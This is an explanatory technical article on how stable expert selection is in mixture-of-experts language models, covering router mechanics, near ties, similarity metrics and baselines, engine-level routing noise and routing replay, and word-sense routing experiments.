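# How stable expert selection is in mixture-of-experts language models when prompts change or experts are forced

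## How a router chooses experts, and what it means for the choice to be stable

A mixture-of-experts language model is a transformer, the standard architecture for generating text, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many parallel sub-networks called experts. For every token (a word or a piece of one), a router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores process the token. Developers can therefore make a model larger without a proportional increase in computation per token. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which each token has access to 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion.

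The router's choice is discrete, so anyone who can run the model can log it as a short list of expert numbers for each token in each layer. Researchers have used these logs to ask whether rewording a prompt changes which experts the router selects, and whether forcing the model to use different experts changes its answer. Both questions concern the stability of expert selection, meaning how far the lists stay the same when something else about the run changes. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, because the measurements require access to the router's scores.

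### One token through one layer

At each layer a vector of numbers, the hidden state, represents the token. Attention runs first and adds information from earlier tokens to that vector. The model then normalises the result and hands it to the router, which in most current models is a single matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying the matrix by the hidden state gives one score per expert. The layer keeps the k highest scores (top-k selection), turns them into gate weights, runs the k selected experts on the hidden state, multiplies each output by its gate weight and adds the results. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the scores are. With h for the hidden state, W for the router matrix, E for the routed experts and F for the m shared ones, the layer's output y is

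$$s = Wh,\qquad S=\mathrm{TopK}(s,k),\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{s_j}},\qquad y=\sum_{i\in S} g_i\,E_i(h)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}F_j(h).$$

The model adds y to the residual stream, the running sum that later layers use as input. Some routers add a fixed bias to each score.

In a toy example, a layer has four experts, A to D, with k = 2 and no shared expert. The hidden state is (1, 2), and the router's rows are (1.0, 0.5) for A, (0.2, 0.6) for B, (0.38, 0.5) for C and (−0.5, 0) for D. Multiplying each row by the hidden state and summing gives scores of 2.00, 1.40, 1.38 and −0.50. The layer selects A and B, with gate weights of 0.65 and 0.35, and does not run C or D. If A returns (1, 0) for this token and B returns (0, 2), the output is 0.65 × (1, 0) + 0.35 × (0, 2), or about (0.65, 0.71).

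Models differ in how they compute the gate weights. Mixtral normalises over the selected experts only, as in the formula above, and so do the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) instead normalises over all 64 experts in a layer and uses the eight selected values unchanged, so the weights add up to less than one. By that rule, A and B would get 0.46 and 0.25 in the toy layer. Published formulas are not always reliable on this point. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives Mixtral's rule for four models, including OLMoE. A tester who needs exact gate weights should take the rule from the model's code.

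Shared experts process every token, so the router does not control their part of the layer's work. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued in *DeepSeekMoE* that shared experts can hold knowledge many tokens need, so that the routed experts do not each have to learn it. In their two-billion-parameter model, they switched off the one shared expert and let each token use one more routed expert to keep the computation constant. The model's loss on the Pile, a large text collection, rose from 1.808 to 2.414. This is a harsh test because the routed experts had trained alongside the shared one, but it shows how much of the layer's output a log of routed experts can leave out. Muennighoff and colleagues, however, found no benefit from a shared expert in their own training experiments and left it out of their model.

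### The models that recur

Most of the published measurements come from a handful of models.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token (k) | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | none |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | none |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | none |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | none |

Most of these figures come from the developers' documents, including *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and Qwen's 2024 announcement of Qwen1.5-MoE. The figures for DeepSeek-V2-Lite come from Yoon and colleagues and from *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025), which agree. Papers count experts differently, so their totals may not match. Some give Qwen1.5-MoE 64 experts, including shared ones, while *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) lists the shared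 part as a single expert four times as wide as a routed one.

A Mixtral layer can select 28 different pairs of experts, an OLMoE layer about 4.4 billion different sets of eight, and a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer about 1.4 trillion. Requiring two runs to use exactly the same experts is therefore a much stricter test in the larger layers, which is one reason to also report expert overlap, the share of selected experts that two runs have in common.

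### Near ties

In the toy layer, B scored only 0.02 higher than C. The table below shows what happens when individual scores change, assuming C would return (0, −2) for this token.

| Change | Scores of A, B, C, D | Selected | Gate weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00, 1.40, 1.38, −0.50 | A, B | 0.65, 0.35 | (0.65, 0.71) |
| C rises by 0.03 | 2.00, 1.40, 1.41, −0.50 | A, C | 0.64, 0.36 | (0.64, −0.71) |
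| D rises by 1.80 | 2.00, 1.40, 1.38, 1.30 | A, B | 0.65, 0.35 | (0.65, 0.71) |
| A rises by 2.00 | 4.00, 1.40, 1.38, −0.50 | A, B | 0.93, 0.07 | (0.93, 0.14) |
| All rise by 5.00 | 7.00, 6.40, 6.38, 4.50 | A, B | 0.65, 0.35 | (0.65, 0.71) |

A change of 0.03 in one score replaces an expert and reverses the sign of half the output, while a change sixty times as large in D's score has no effect. (Under OLMoE's rule, the same experts would be selected, but D would take a larger share of the total, and the weights of A and B would fall to 0.39 and 0.21.) Top-k selection is discontinuous in the sense that the output jumps from one value to another when C's score passes B's.

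A selection can withstand more movement in the scores when the gap between the k-th and the (k+1)-th score is larger. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines this gap as the routing margin. If every score moves by less than half the margin, the set cannot change, because the lowest selected score cannot fall far enough to meet the highest unselected score as it rises. In the toy layer, this guarantee covers movements below 0.01. Larger movements may or may not change the set, as the rows for C and D show. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) gives the same rule but notes that some systems cap the number of tokens an expert may take. In those systems, the experts that run can differ from the top k even when the scores have barely moved.

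*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that top-k selection divides the space of possible hidden states into regions, each with a fixed set of experts. The jumps occur on the borders between regions, where a selected and an unselected expert tie. The borders have zero volume, but a small change can push a nearby hidden state across one. Ties between exactly two experts account for nearly all of the space near a border, and a hidden state that drifts at random will, with probability one, first cross a border of that kind. Random drift is a model of noise and a poor model of an edited prompt, which pushes the hidden state in a particular direction. Still, the result suggests that the smallest routing changes should replace only the lowest-ranked selected expert. That expert has the lowest gate weight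 of the k. If the weights add up to one, its weight is at most an eighth when k is 8, but can be close to half when k is 2.

Near ties between experts are common enough that slight noise changes some selections. *L2R* (2026), a paper on alternative router designs, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the inputs of an ordinary linear router. The top-scoring expert stayed the same for 97.4% of tokens. The average overlap of the top-8 sets, counted as experts in both sets divided by experts in either, was 0.968. One swap among eight lowers this measure only to 0.78, so if every change was a single swap, about one token in seven had a different set. Router design also affects stability. A variant that compressed the hidden state to a few dimensions before scoring it kept its top expert for only 67.3% of tokens under the same noise.

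### Why wording can change the selection

If routing depended only on a token's identity, rewording a prompt would change the experts only for the altered words. *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that routing in its models came close to this, depending mostly on token identity and very little on context.

Earlier words in a prompt can affect which experts the router chooses for a token, because attention runs before the router in every block and mixes information from those words into the token's hidden state. By the later layers, the hidden state has been through many rounds of this mixing. An edit early in a prompt can therefore change the selection for every token that follows, including tokens identical in both versions. It cannot affect the tokens before it, because attention in these models draws only on earlier positions.

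Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, checked this directly on gpt-oss-20b by placing the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. The experts chosen in the two contexts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. This is one example from one model, but Mixtral's routing logs are consistent with it. Jiang and colleagues counted how often two neighbouring tokens had the same top-scoring expert. In the first layer the rate was about 14% on eight kinds of text, slightly above the 12.5% expected by chance, whereas in a middle layer it was between 24% and 28%. Neighbouring tokens are usually different words in nearly the same context, so the rate should rise with depth if context gains influence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the OpenMoE models had not been trained for long enough. Those models were trained on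 a little over one trillion tokens at most, against five trillion for OLMoE, which fits the suggestion but does not test it.

A change of wording moves the hidden state, which can change all the scores at once, whereas the table of near ties changed only one at a time. In the toy layer, raising the first number of the hidden state from 1 to 1.2 gives scores of 2.20, 1.44, 1.46 and −0.60, and C replaces B. Raising the second number from 2 to 4, a change ten times as large, leaves A and B selected. The effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, and a linear router does not respond at all to changes in some directions.

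### Selection, output and behaviour

Claims that routing is stable or unstable often conflate three questions: whether the selected experts changed, whether that change altered the layer's output, and whether the model's behaviour changed. Logs of the selected experts show only whether the selection changed. Measuring the effect on the output requires comparing the vectors that the layer produces with the original and altered sets of experts. Behaviour has to be measured on generated text or on the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers.

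In the toy layer, selection and output do not always change together. When A's score rose by two points, the router selected the same experts, but the output was very different. If C happened to return nearly the same vector as B, swapping them would count as a routing change but have almost no effect on the output.

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest case of expert selection changing without a detectable change in behaviour. They identified experts whose use changed when a prompt mentioned a demographic group, then lowered those experts' router probabilities before top-k selection. In the layers where they intervened, the set of selected experts changed for 99.7% of tokens in OLMoE and 99.4% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They then measured how often each model gave the higher likelihood to the more stereotyped of two nearly identical sentences. The rate went from 68.4% to 67.8% in OLMoE and from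 60.5% to 59.7% in Qwen3, and neither change was statistically significant.

Judging from the routing logs alone, one would have expected the model to change much more than it did. This may be partly because the intervention shifted only 4.9% of router probability away from the originally selected experts in OLMoE, and 8.5% in Qwen3. It also changed routing in only one of OLMoE's 16 layers and three of Qwen3's 48, so the other layers may have compensated. Or the replacement experts may function much like the ones they replaced. Counting changed expert sets and comparing benchmark scores cannot separate these explanations, because neither measures how the layer's output changed.

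The choice of route does matter for some tokens. Yoon and colleagues replaced the selected experts in the final layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with other sets of eight, one token at a time, while the model processed correct solutions to mathematics problems. For about 79% of tokens, nearly any route worked: the standard one gave the correct next token a probability of 99.6%, and the best of the 33 routes they tried gave it 99.8%. For the 7% of tokens where the model was least sure, the figures were 40.2% and 60.6%. Picking the best of 33 routes after seeing the results makes the alternatives look better than they are, but the difference between the two groups is far too large to come from that alone. An average over all tokens would mostly reflect the ones that are easy to predict.

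Behaviour can also change when the selection does not. A reworded prompt alters the hidden state that the selected experts process, the gate weights on their outputs, the contribution of any shared experts and the information that attention carries forward. Two prompts could use identical experts in every layer and still lead to different answers, so a high overlap in selected experts is not evidence that the model processed the prompts in the same way.

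## Measuring the difference between two sets of expert choices

Anyone comparing two routing logs has to decide which tokens to pair, how to score each pair of expert lists, and what score to expect from identical or unrelated prompts. Papers differ on all three, and the same two logs can look almost unchanged on one measure and almost completely changed on another.

### One token in one layer

Suppose a router selects eight of a layer's 64 experts for each token. For one token, it selects experts 1 to 8 in the first run, and experts 1 to 7 and expert 9 in the second. In the first run, it gives expert 8 a probability of 0.031 and expert 9 a probability of 0.030. In the second, these two values are swapped. All other probabilities stay the same, and the selected experts hold half of the total probability in both runs.

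| Measure | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changed sets | 1 if the sets differ in any way, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Expert overlap | Shared experts divided by k | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| Jaccard similarity | Shared experts divided by all experts that appear in either set | 7/9 = 0.778 |
| Total variation, router probabilities | Half the sum of the absolute differences, over all 64 experts | 0.001 |
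| Total variation, gate weights | The same, after rescaling the selected experts' weights to add up to one | 0.062 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, router probabilities | See the formula below | 0.000008 |

The first measure gives the same result whether one expert or all eight are swapped. Overlap and Jaccard similarity depend on the number of swaps, but Jaccard is lower for any partial overlap. An overlap of o gives a Jaccard similarity of o/(2 − o), so a Jaccard of 0.78 in one paper and an overlap of 0.875 in another can describe the same change. When Lee and colleagues altered the selected set for 99.7% of OLMoE's tokens, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.461, which corresponds to about five of the eight experts remaining selected.

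Some measures are not calculated the way their names suggest. Wang and colleagues use a "Hamming similarity" that divides the number of shared experts by the number of experts in the layer instead of by k, so two identical sets of eight experts from a layer of 64 score only 0.125.

The remaining rows of the table compare probability distributions. Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution, P, into the other, Q. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each of them with their average, M:

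$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_i|P_i-Q_i|,\qquad \mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence are both zero for identical distributions. Total variation distance has a maximum of 1, and Jensen-Shannon divergence has a maximum of about 0.69 with natural logarithms or 1 with base-2 logarithms.

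In the example, total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence over all 64 experts are both close to zero, even though the layer ran a different expert, because experts 8 and 9 were nearly tied and barely changed in probability. Total variation of the gate weights is 62 times larger than over all 64 experts because expert 9 had no weight in the first run. *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) uses the gate-weight version alongside Jaccard similarity. A figure for total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence means little unless the paper states which distribution it describes.

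Gate weights can also change while the set of selected experts stays the same. When A's score rose by two points in the toy layer with four experts, the weights went from 0.65 and 0.35 to 0.93 and 0.07. Measures based on sets would show no change, while the total variation of the gate weights would be 0.28. Reporting one measure of each kind is therefore worthwhile. Neither kind measures what the experts do to the token, as Caruzzo and colleagues point out.

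### Overlap expected by chance

If two sets of k experts are chosen at random from the E routed experts in a layer, each expert in the first set has a k/E chance of also being in the second. The sets therefore share k × k/E experts on average, which is an expected overlap of k/E as a fraction of k.

This baseline differs a great deal between models, so raw overlaps are not comparable. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, faced this problem when they compared Mixtral models, which select two of eight experts, with DeepSeek-R1, which selects eight of 256. They subtracted the expected number of shared experts from the observed number and divided by the largest possible difference. In terms of overlap, their score is

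$$\text{corrected overlap}=\frac{o-k/E}{1-k/E}.$$

A score of 1 means the sets are identical, 0 means they overlap as much as random sets would, and a negative score means they overlap less than that. The example with seven shared experts scores (0.875 − 0.125)/(1 − 0.125) = 0.857.

| Model | Selected / total | Chance overlap | Chance Jaccard | Corrected score when half the experts are shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
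| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 / 8 | 0.25 | 0.179 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 8 / 64 | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 / 128 | 0.0625 | 0.034 | 0.47 |

Jaccard similarity needs its own baseline. *RA-MoE* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models for new languages, simulated random sets of eight from 64 experts and got an average Jaccard similarity of 0.071, consistent with the table. Using 0.125 as that baseline would make a similarity of 0.10 look worse than chance when it is better.

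The formula assumes that a random token is equally likely to use any expert, but real routers select some experts more often than others. In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) logged 851 C programs that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote in response to one prompt. The model selects eight of 256 experts per layer. In one middle layer, one expert was selected for 67% of tokens and another was never selected.

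When some experts are used more than others, two sets of selected experts overlap more by chance. If an expert is selected for a fraction p of the tokens in one text and a fraction q in the other, it will be in both sets for about p × q of randomly paired tokens. Adding this product over all experts gives the expected number in common. The expert used for 67% of tokens adds 0.67 × 0.67, or 0.45, to this total, whereas all 256 experts together would add only 0.25 if they were used evenly. Some of the unevenness must arise because every text was a sorting program, but a test with closely related prompts would have the same problem.

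A better baseline is the model's measured overlap on unrelated texts, which can replace k/E in the formula. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) takes a similar approach with classes of images. It starts with the overlap between two classes, subtracts their typical overlap with all the other classes, and divides the result by the standard deviation across pairs.

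The upper end of the scale may need adjusting too, because different samples of the same language can overlap by less than 1. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) compared the experts a model used on two separate halves of the data for one language and found an overlap of 0.95. The same procedure gave 0.741 for Spanish and French and 0.243 for English and Chinese. The Spanish and French result should therefore be judged against 0.95 rather than 1.

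### Matching tokens or pooling a text

A tester can compare expert choices token by token when both runs contain the same tokens. If only the system instruction changes, the user's question is identical in both runs, so the tester can pair its tokens even if a longer instruction shifts their positions. To keep the model's answer identical too, the tester can use teacher forcing, which means running the model over a fixed text instead of letting it generate its own. Without teacher forcing, the two answers soon contain different words, and a routing difference may only reflect those different words.

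The tokens in two paraphrases have no natural pairing. For example, the third token of "How do I reset my password?" does not correspond to the third token of "What is the way to change a forgotten password?" One solution is to compare only the tokens that both versions share, such as those in a common final sentence or in the same answer placed after each version. Another is to align the texts first.

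Extra comments and blank lines shifted the code in some of the programs Hayashi and colleagues compared, so matching tokens by position would often have paired unrelated code. They instead grouped programs that compiled to identical assembly code, lined up the matching stretches of text, and separated positions with the same token from positions with different tokens. Within these groups, the average Jaccard similarity between expert sets was 0.649 for identical tokens and 0.179 for different ones, compared with about 0.016 for random sets.

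Pairs of different tokens far outnumbered pairs of identical tokens, so the average over all pairs was close to the figure for different tokens and obscured how similarly the model routed repeated tokens. Similarity also fell with distance from a shared context. Among 20 pairs of programs with a common beginning, Jaccard similarity for identical tokens was 0.578 just after the programs split and 0.294 after 200 further tokens, presumably because the contexts had grown apart.

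The alternative is to pool the tokens of each text before comparing. Wang and colleagues count how often each expert appears in a text's selected sets and divide by the total number of selections, which gives a usage frequency for every expert. They then calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists of frequencies, u and v:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

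The result is 1 when the two texts use the experts in the same proportions and 0 when they have no experts in common. Developers usually train routers to spread tokens across the experts, and two long texts that both use every expert about equally will score close to 1 even if their subjects are unrelated.

Other pooled measures compare only the most-used experts. Wang and colleagues find the smallest set of experts that accounts for 80% of each text's selections, then calculate the Jaccard similarity between two texts' sets. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) does the same with the top k experts for each subject area. These measures are easy to interpret but depend on the cut-off, since an expert just below it is ignored even if it is used almost as often as one that counts fully.

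Pooling expert choices across tokens can hide a complete change in routing. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the first run uses experts A and B for the first token and C and D for the second. If the second run does the reverse, each expert is still used once. The pooled counts then have a cosine similarity of 1 and the same most-used experts, even though the token-by-token overlap is zero. For matched tokens with equal weight, the total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence of the pooled distributions can be smaller than the average of the token-level values, but never larger.

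A comparison can also leave out most of the distribution. *RA-MoE* compared how a DeepSeek-V2 model divided router probability among experts associated with mathematics problems in English, Chinese and Spanish. The Jensen-Shannon divergence was at most 0.0033. But those experts received only about 18% of the probability. The calculation rescaled their share to sum to one, so the result does not cover the other 82%.

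### Routing changes when the text stays the same

Rounding errors can change the selected experts even when two runs process the same text. Software may add the same numbers in a different order, or at a different precision, depending on the hardware and on what else it is processing. The resulting tiny differences in the hidden state can reverse the order of two experts with nearly equal scores.

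Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often this happens between two engines, the programs that run the model. Reinforcement learning commonly uses one engine to generate answers and another to calculate the training updates. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, an engine for generating text, then ran the same text through Megatron, a training engine, and compared the selected experts:

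- About 10% of routing decisions differed, counting each token in each layer as one decision.
- 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one of the model's 48 layers.
- The average token had about six differences in total.

With eight experts selected in each of 48 layers, a token has 384 expert selections. If six of them differ between two runs, the expert overlap is about 0.98. The same data can therefore show that 94% of tokens took a different route and that 98% of expert selections stayed the same. If one run used SGLang and the other Megatron, a 94% rerouting rate would not be evidence that rewording the prompt had an effect.

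The differences varied by token and by layer. If each layer had an independent 10% chance of changing, more than 99% of tokens would have changed in at least one layer, so the lower observed figure suggests that the changes cluster on certain tokens. Ma and colleagues found such clusters. The digit "0" averaged 17 differences, and "frac", part of the command for writing a fraction, averaged 16.6. They suggest that calculation makes hidden states change more sharply, but did not test this. The differences also grew with depth, from an average of 0.019 per token in the first layer to 0.210 in layer 36, before falling in the last few layers.

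To remove the differences, Ma and colleagues recorded the experts that SGLang selected and made Megatron use the same ones. They call this Rollout Routing Replay. Megatron still calculates the gate weights from its own router scores, s, but only over the recorded set R:

$$g_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in R}e^{s_j}}\quad\text{for } i\in R,\qquad g_i=0\ \text{otherwise}.$$

Replay makes the expert overlap exactly 1 by construction. The gate weights and everything else the two engines calculate can still differ a little. To see how much the expert choices mattered, Ma and colleagues compared the probabilities the engines gave to the generated tokens, using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Replay reduced the divergence from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 they measured for Qwen3-8B, a dense model (one without separate experts). Changed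 routes therefore accounted for about half of the disagreement between the engines.

They repeated the comparison on four models, three of them from other families. The last two columns of the table give the number of tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two.

| Model | KL divergence, no replay | KL divergence, with replay | Tokens per million off by more than twofold, no replay | The same, with replay |
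|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.00137 | 0.00070 | 254 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (fine-tuned) | 0.00406 | 0.00117 | 2,250 | 216 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (fine-tuned) | 0.00103 | 0.00050 | 98 | 1.1 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 0.00037 | 0.00019 | 17 | 0.7 |

Replay reduced the rare large errors far more than the average disagreement. These errors can matter in training because the update depends on the ratio between the probabilities. In one setting, a run with a common reinforcement learning algorithm collapsed at step 60 without replay, while the run with replay stayed stable for all 180 steps. The best average score on mathematics tests was 62.2 without replay and 71.8 with it. Freezing the router's weights did not prevent a collapse, which is unsurprising because a frozen router still responds to changes in the hidden state.

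Others have since adopted the method. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping reinforcement learning stable. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system that returns the selected experts along with the generated text. The log of selected experts has one row fewer than the text has tokens, so a tester who reuses such logs should check that each row matches the right token.

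Some noise remains even with a single engine. When Ma and colleagues ran the same text through Megatron twice, the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities was 0.00084, more than half the divergence between the two engines. They don't report how many experts changed in this test, so a tester has to measure that on their own system.

The order in which a model adds its experts' outputs can by itself change the text it generates. DeepSeek-V4-Flash selects six experts per token, so their outputs can be added in 720 orders. In *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, Zhu (2026) froze the model's state at one layer and tried every order under one rounding scheme, which produced ten different continuations of the same prompt. Zhu also found that two runs can produce the same token while their stored attention states differ, and that this difference can alter the text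 later, so matching text does not prove that the routes matched. These experiments show that rounding can change the output, but not how often this happens in ordinary software. The noise is also avoidable, since under another rounding scheme all 192 test runs kept exactly the same routes as the unmodified software.

Other requests in the same batch can also affect the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) varied these requests and got one distinct completion from the dense model Qwen3-8B, two each from Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense Qwen3-14B, and three or four from gpt-oss-20b. The experiments do not show that routing caused the differences, because they did not record which experts ran and the output of one dense model also varied. They are still a good reason to keep the batch the same when comparing prompts.

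The amount of noise will differ between models. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) found that layers with more, smaller experts have more near ties and much less reproducible routing, although that result concerns differences that build up during training. A tester can check a finished model with a noise test like the one in *L2R*, applied to one layer at a time. *Variational Routing* (2026) did this with Granite-MoE-3B, and even very small noise sharply reduced agreement between the selected sets.

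### Unrelated prompts, length and templates

The difference between two sets of expert choices can be compared with the difference between repeated runs, where nothing has changed, and between unrelated prompts, where almost everything has. Wang and colleagues collected solutions that 60 models wrote to 30 competition mathematics problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem written by different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts. Solutions to different problems written by the same model shared about as many, so the 60% overlap is not evidence that the problem determines the experts. Two solutions to the same problem written by the same model shared far more.

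The unrelated prompt should differ only in content. *RARE* (2026), which compares routing for refusals and compliant answers, includes refusals of different requests as a control. This shows how much routing varies with the request when the type of response stays the same.

A shared chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation, can make expert usage look similar for unrelated prompts. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, Wang and colleagues found nearly identical pooled usage for a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The similarity was weaker without the template and disappeared as the model generated its answer. Testers should therefore report prompt and answer tokens separately, use the same template for both versions of a prompt, and either leave the template's tokens out of the average or report them on their own.

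Prompt length matters because an added word changes the context of every later token, whatever the word means. Lee and colleagues inserted demographic terms that made prompts 1.2 to 1.7 tokens longer on average, and they repeated their OLMoE test on sentence pairs of equal length. Repetition also has an effect, since the pooled expert usage of unrelated texts became more similar when Wang and colleagues duplicated each input up to 12 times. A neutral instruction with the same number of tokens is a suitable control for a test of added instructions.

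### A protocol for comparing two prompts

1. Fix the model version, engine, numerical precision, batch and chat template. Log the selected experts and their gate weights for every token and layer. Expert numbers alone take 768 bytes per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B if each uses two bytes.
2. Write many pairs of prompts that differ only in the feature under test. For each pair, add an unrelated prompt with the same template and length.
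3. Choose which tokens to compare before looking at the results. Use tokens that appear in both versions, and run the model over the same fixed answer after each. If no tokens match, pool each text and state that the result is pooled.
4. Run every original prompt twice without changes. If the two runs differ by nearly as much as the two versions of the prompt, improve the set-up before going on.
5. Calculate expert overlap and total variation of the gate weights in each layer. Average over the tokens of a prompt first, then over prompts, so that long prompts do not dominate.
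6. Put the overlap on a scale from unrelated prompts (0) to repeated runs (1). If repeated runs overlap by 0.98, unrelated prompts by 0.30 and paraphrases by 0.80, the paraphrases score (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.98 − 0.30), or about 0.74. Give the raw figures and k/E as well.
7. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, because tokens from the same prompt are not independent. Caruzzo and colleagues resampled their 200 prompts 2,000 times.

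## Testing a change of wording, context or language

A change to a text can be as small as putting one word in a new sentence or as large as translating the whole text. Small changes leave more tokens to compare and make it easier to tell whether a routing shift comes from the words or from their meaning. Experiments have tested both extremes, but hardly any have tested changes in between, such as paraphrased prompts.

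### One word in two sentences

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, expanded their earlier comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models to six models. They took 1,000 sentence pairs from Word-in-Context, a dataset in which both sentences contain the same word, sometimes in the same sense and sometimes not. "Carry", for instance, has different senses in a sentence about camping gear and in "sound carries well over water". Each prompt asked the model to define the word in context and supplied the start of an answer, which ended with that word. Olson and colleagues then counted the experts that the two prompts in each pair shared in each layer and corrected the count for chance.

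In all six models, overlap was higher when the word had the same sense in both sentences (p < 0.001, averaged over layers). But the difference was small, less than about 0.08 in every model on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical sets. It was largest in the middle layers, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. The two Llama 4 models select only one routed expert per token, so their results by layer are much noisier. The paper plots the layer results but doesn't tabulate them, so a tester can compare the shape of a new result with the paper's curves more easily than its size in a given layer.

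Two sentences that use a word in the same sense often share a topic too, which could explain the extra overlap. A second test rules this out by keeping the sentence and swapping only the word. In "My last show was glorious!", the replacement was either "splendid", which keeps the meaning, or "notable", which does not. Synonyms again had higher expert overlap with the original word in all six models (p < 0.0001).

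Changing a word's sense affected which experts the routers selected, but replacing the word had a far larger effect. In the Mixtral models, corrected overlap stayed above roughly 0.6 in every layer when the word was the same, but fell to roughly 0.3 or lower in at least one layer when the word was different.

The effect of meaning also tended to be stronger in larger models, except for Llama-4-Scout. This is weak evidence about scale, because the six models come from three families and also differ in their training and number of experts.

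### The dispute over context

These results are hard to reconcile with the 2024 OpenMoE paper's claim that routing depends on the token and hardly at all on its context. Olson and colleagues suggest that earlier models, with 8 to 32 experts, may have had too few to specialise finely. Their own data weaken this explanation, because the two Mixtral models have only eight experts per layer and still showed the effect.

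After their "apple" test on gpt-oss-20b, Wang and colleagues tested a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical context. Expert usage again depended on context in the deeper layers. They attribute OpenMoE's result to insufficient training. Logging expert usage for the same words at successive checkpoints of one model would test that explanation directly.

Their account of why context matters more in deeper layers rests on the router being a linear map. If W is the router matrix and h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states of two tokens, the router scores can differ only so much:

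$$\lVert Wh_1-Wh_2\rVert\;\le\;\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert .$$

Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version that focuses on the directions in which hidden states vary most. They checked it at the middle layer of five models, comparing all pairs of tokens in 16 sequences of web text. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar router scores, but so did some tokens with different hidden states. The selection therefore follows the hidden state as it takes in more context from layer to layer.

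The disagreement may be partly one of degree. In the C programs that Hayashi and colleagues logged, identical tokens had much more similar expert sets than different tokens, so word identity still matters a great deal in a recent model.

Scrambling a text is another way to keep the words and change their context. When Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the tokens of their 16 sequences, the routers gave their top expert a lower probability. They measured only the routers' confidence, so their results don't show how many expert selections changed.

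In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) compared the experts chosen for the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", and found a Jaccard similarity of only 14.3%. Their model is unusual in that it has about 80 million parameters and chooses four of 1,024 tiny experts by cosine similarity, repeating the choice up to three times within a layer. With four experts per choice, 14.3% corresponds to one shared expert out of seven in total, and the 33.3% they found at the third choice corresponds to two out of six.

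Random sets of four from 1,024 would almost never share an expert, so even one in common is well above chance. More importantly, the comparison has no control. A second sentence about a river bank might have changed the selection just as much, in which case the result would reflect the change of context and not the word's sense. The word-sense pairs used by Olson and colleagues include that control. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* reports that context can affect punctuation too, with a colon following different expert paths in different uses.

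### Rewording a whole prompt

A literature search, which was not exhaustive, found no experiment in which researchers reworded whole prompts and recorded which experts the model selected. Such an experiment may exist, but for now any claim about whether routing is stable under paraphrase is an extrapolation from other tests.

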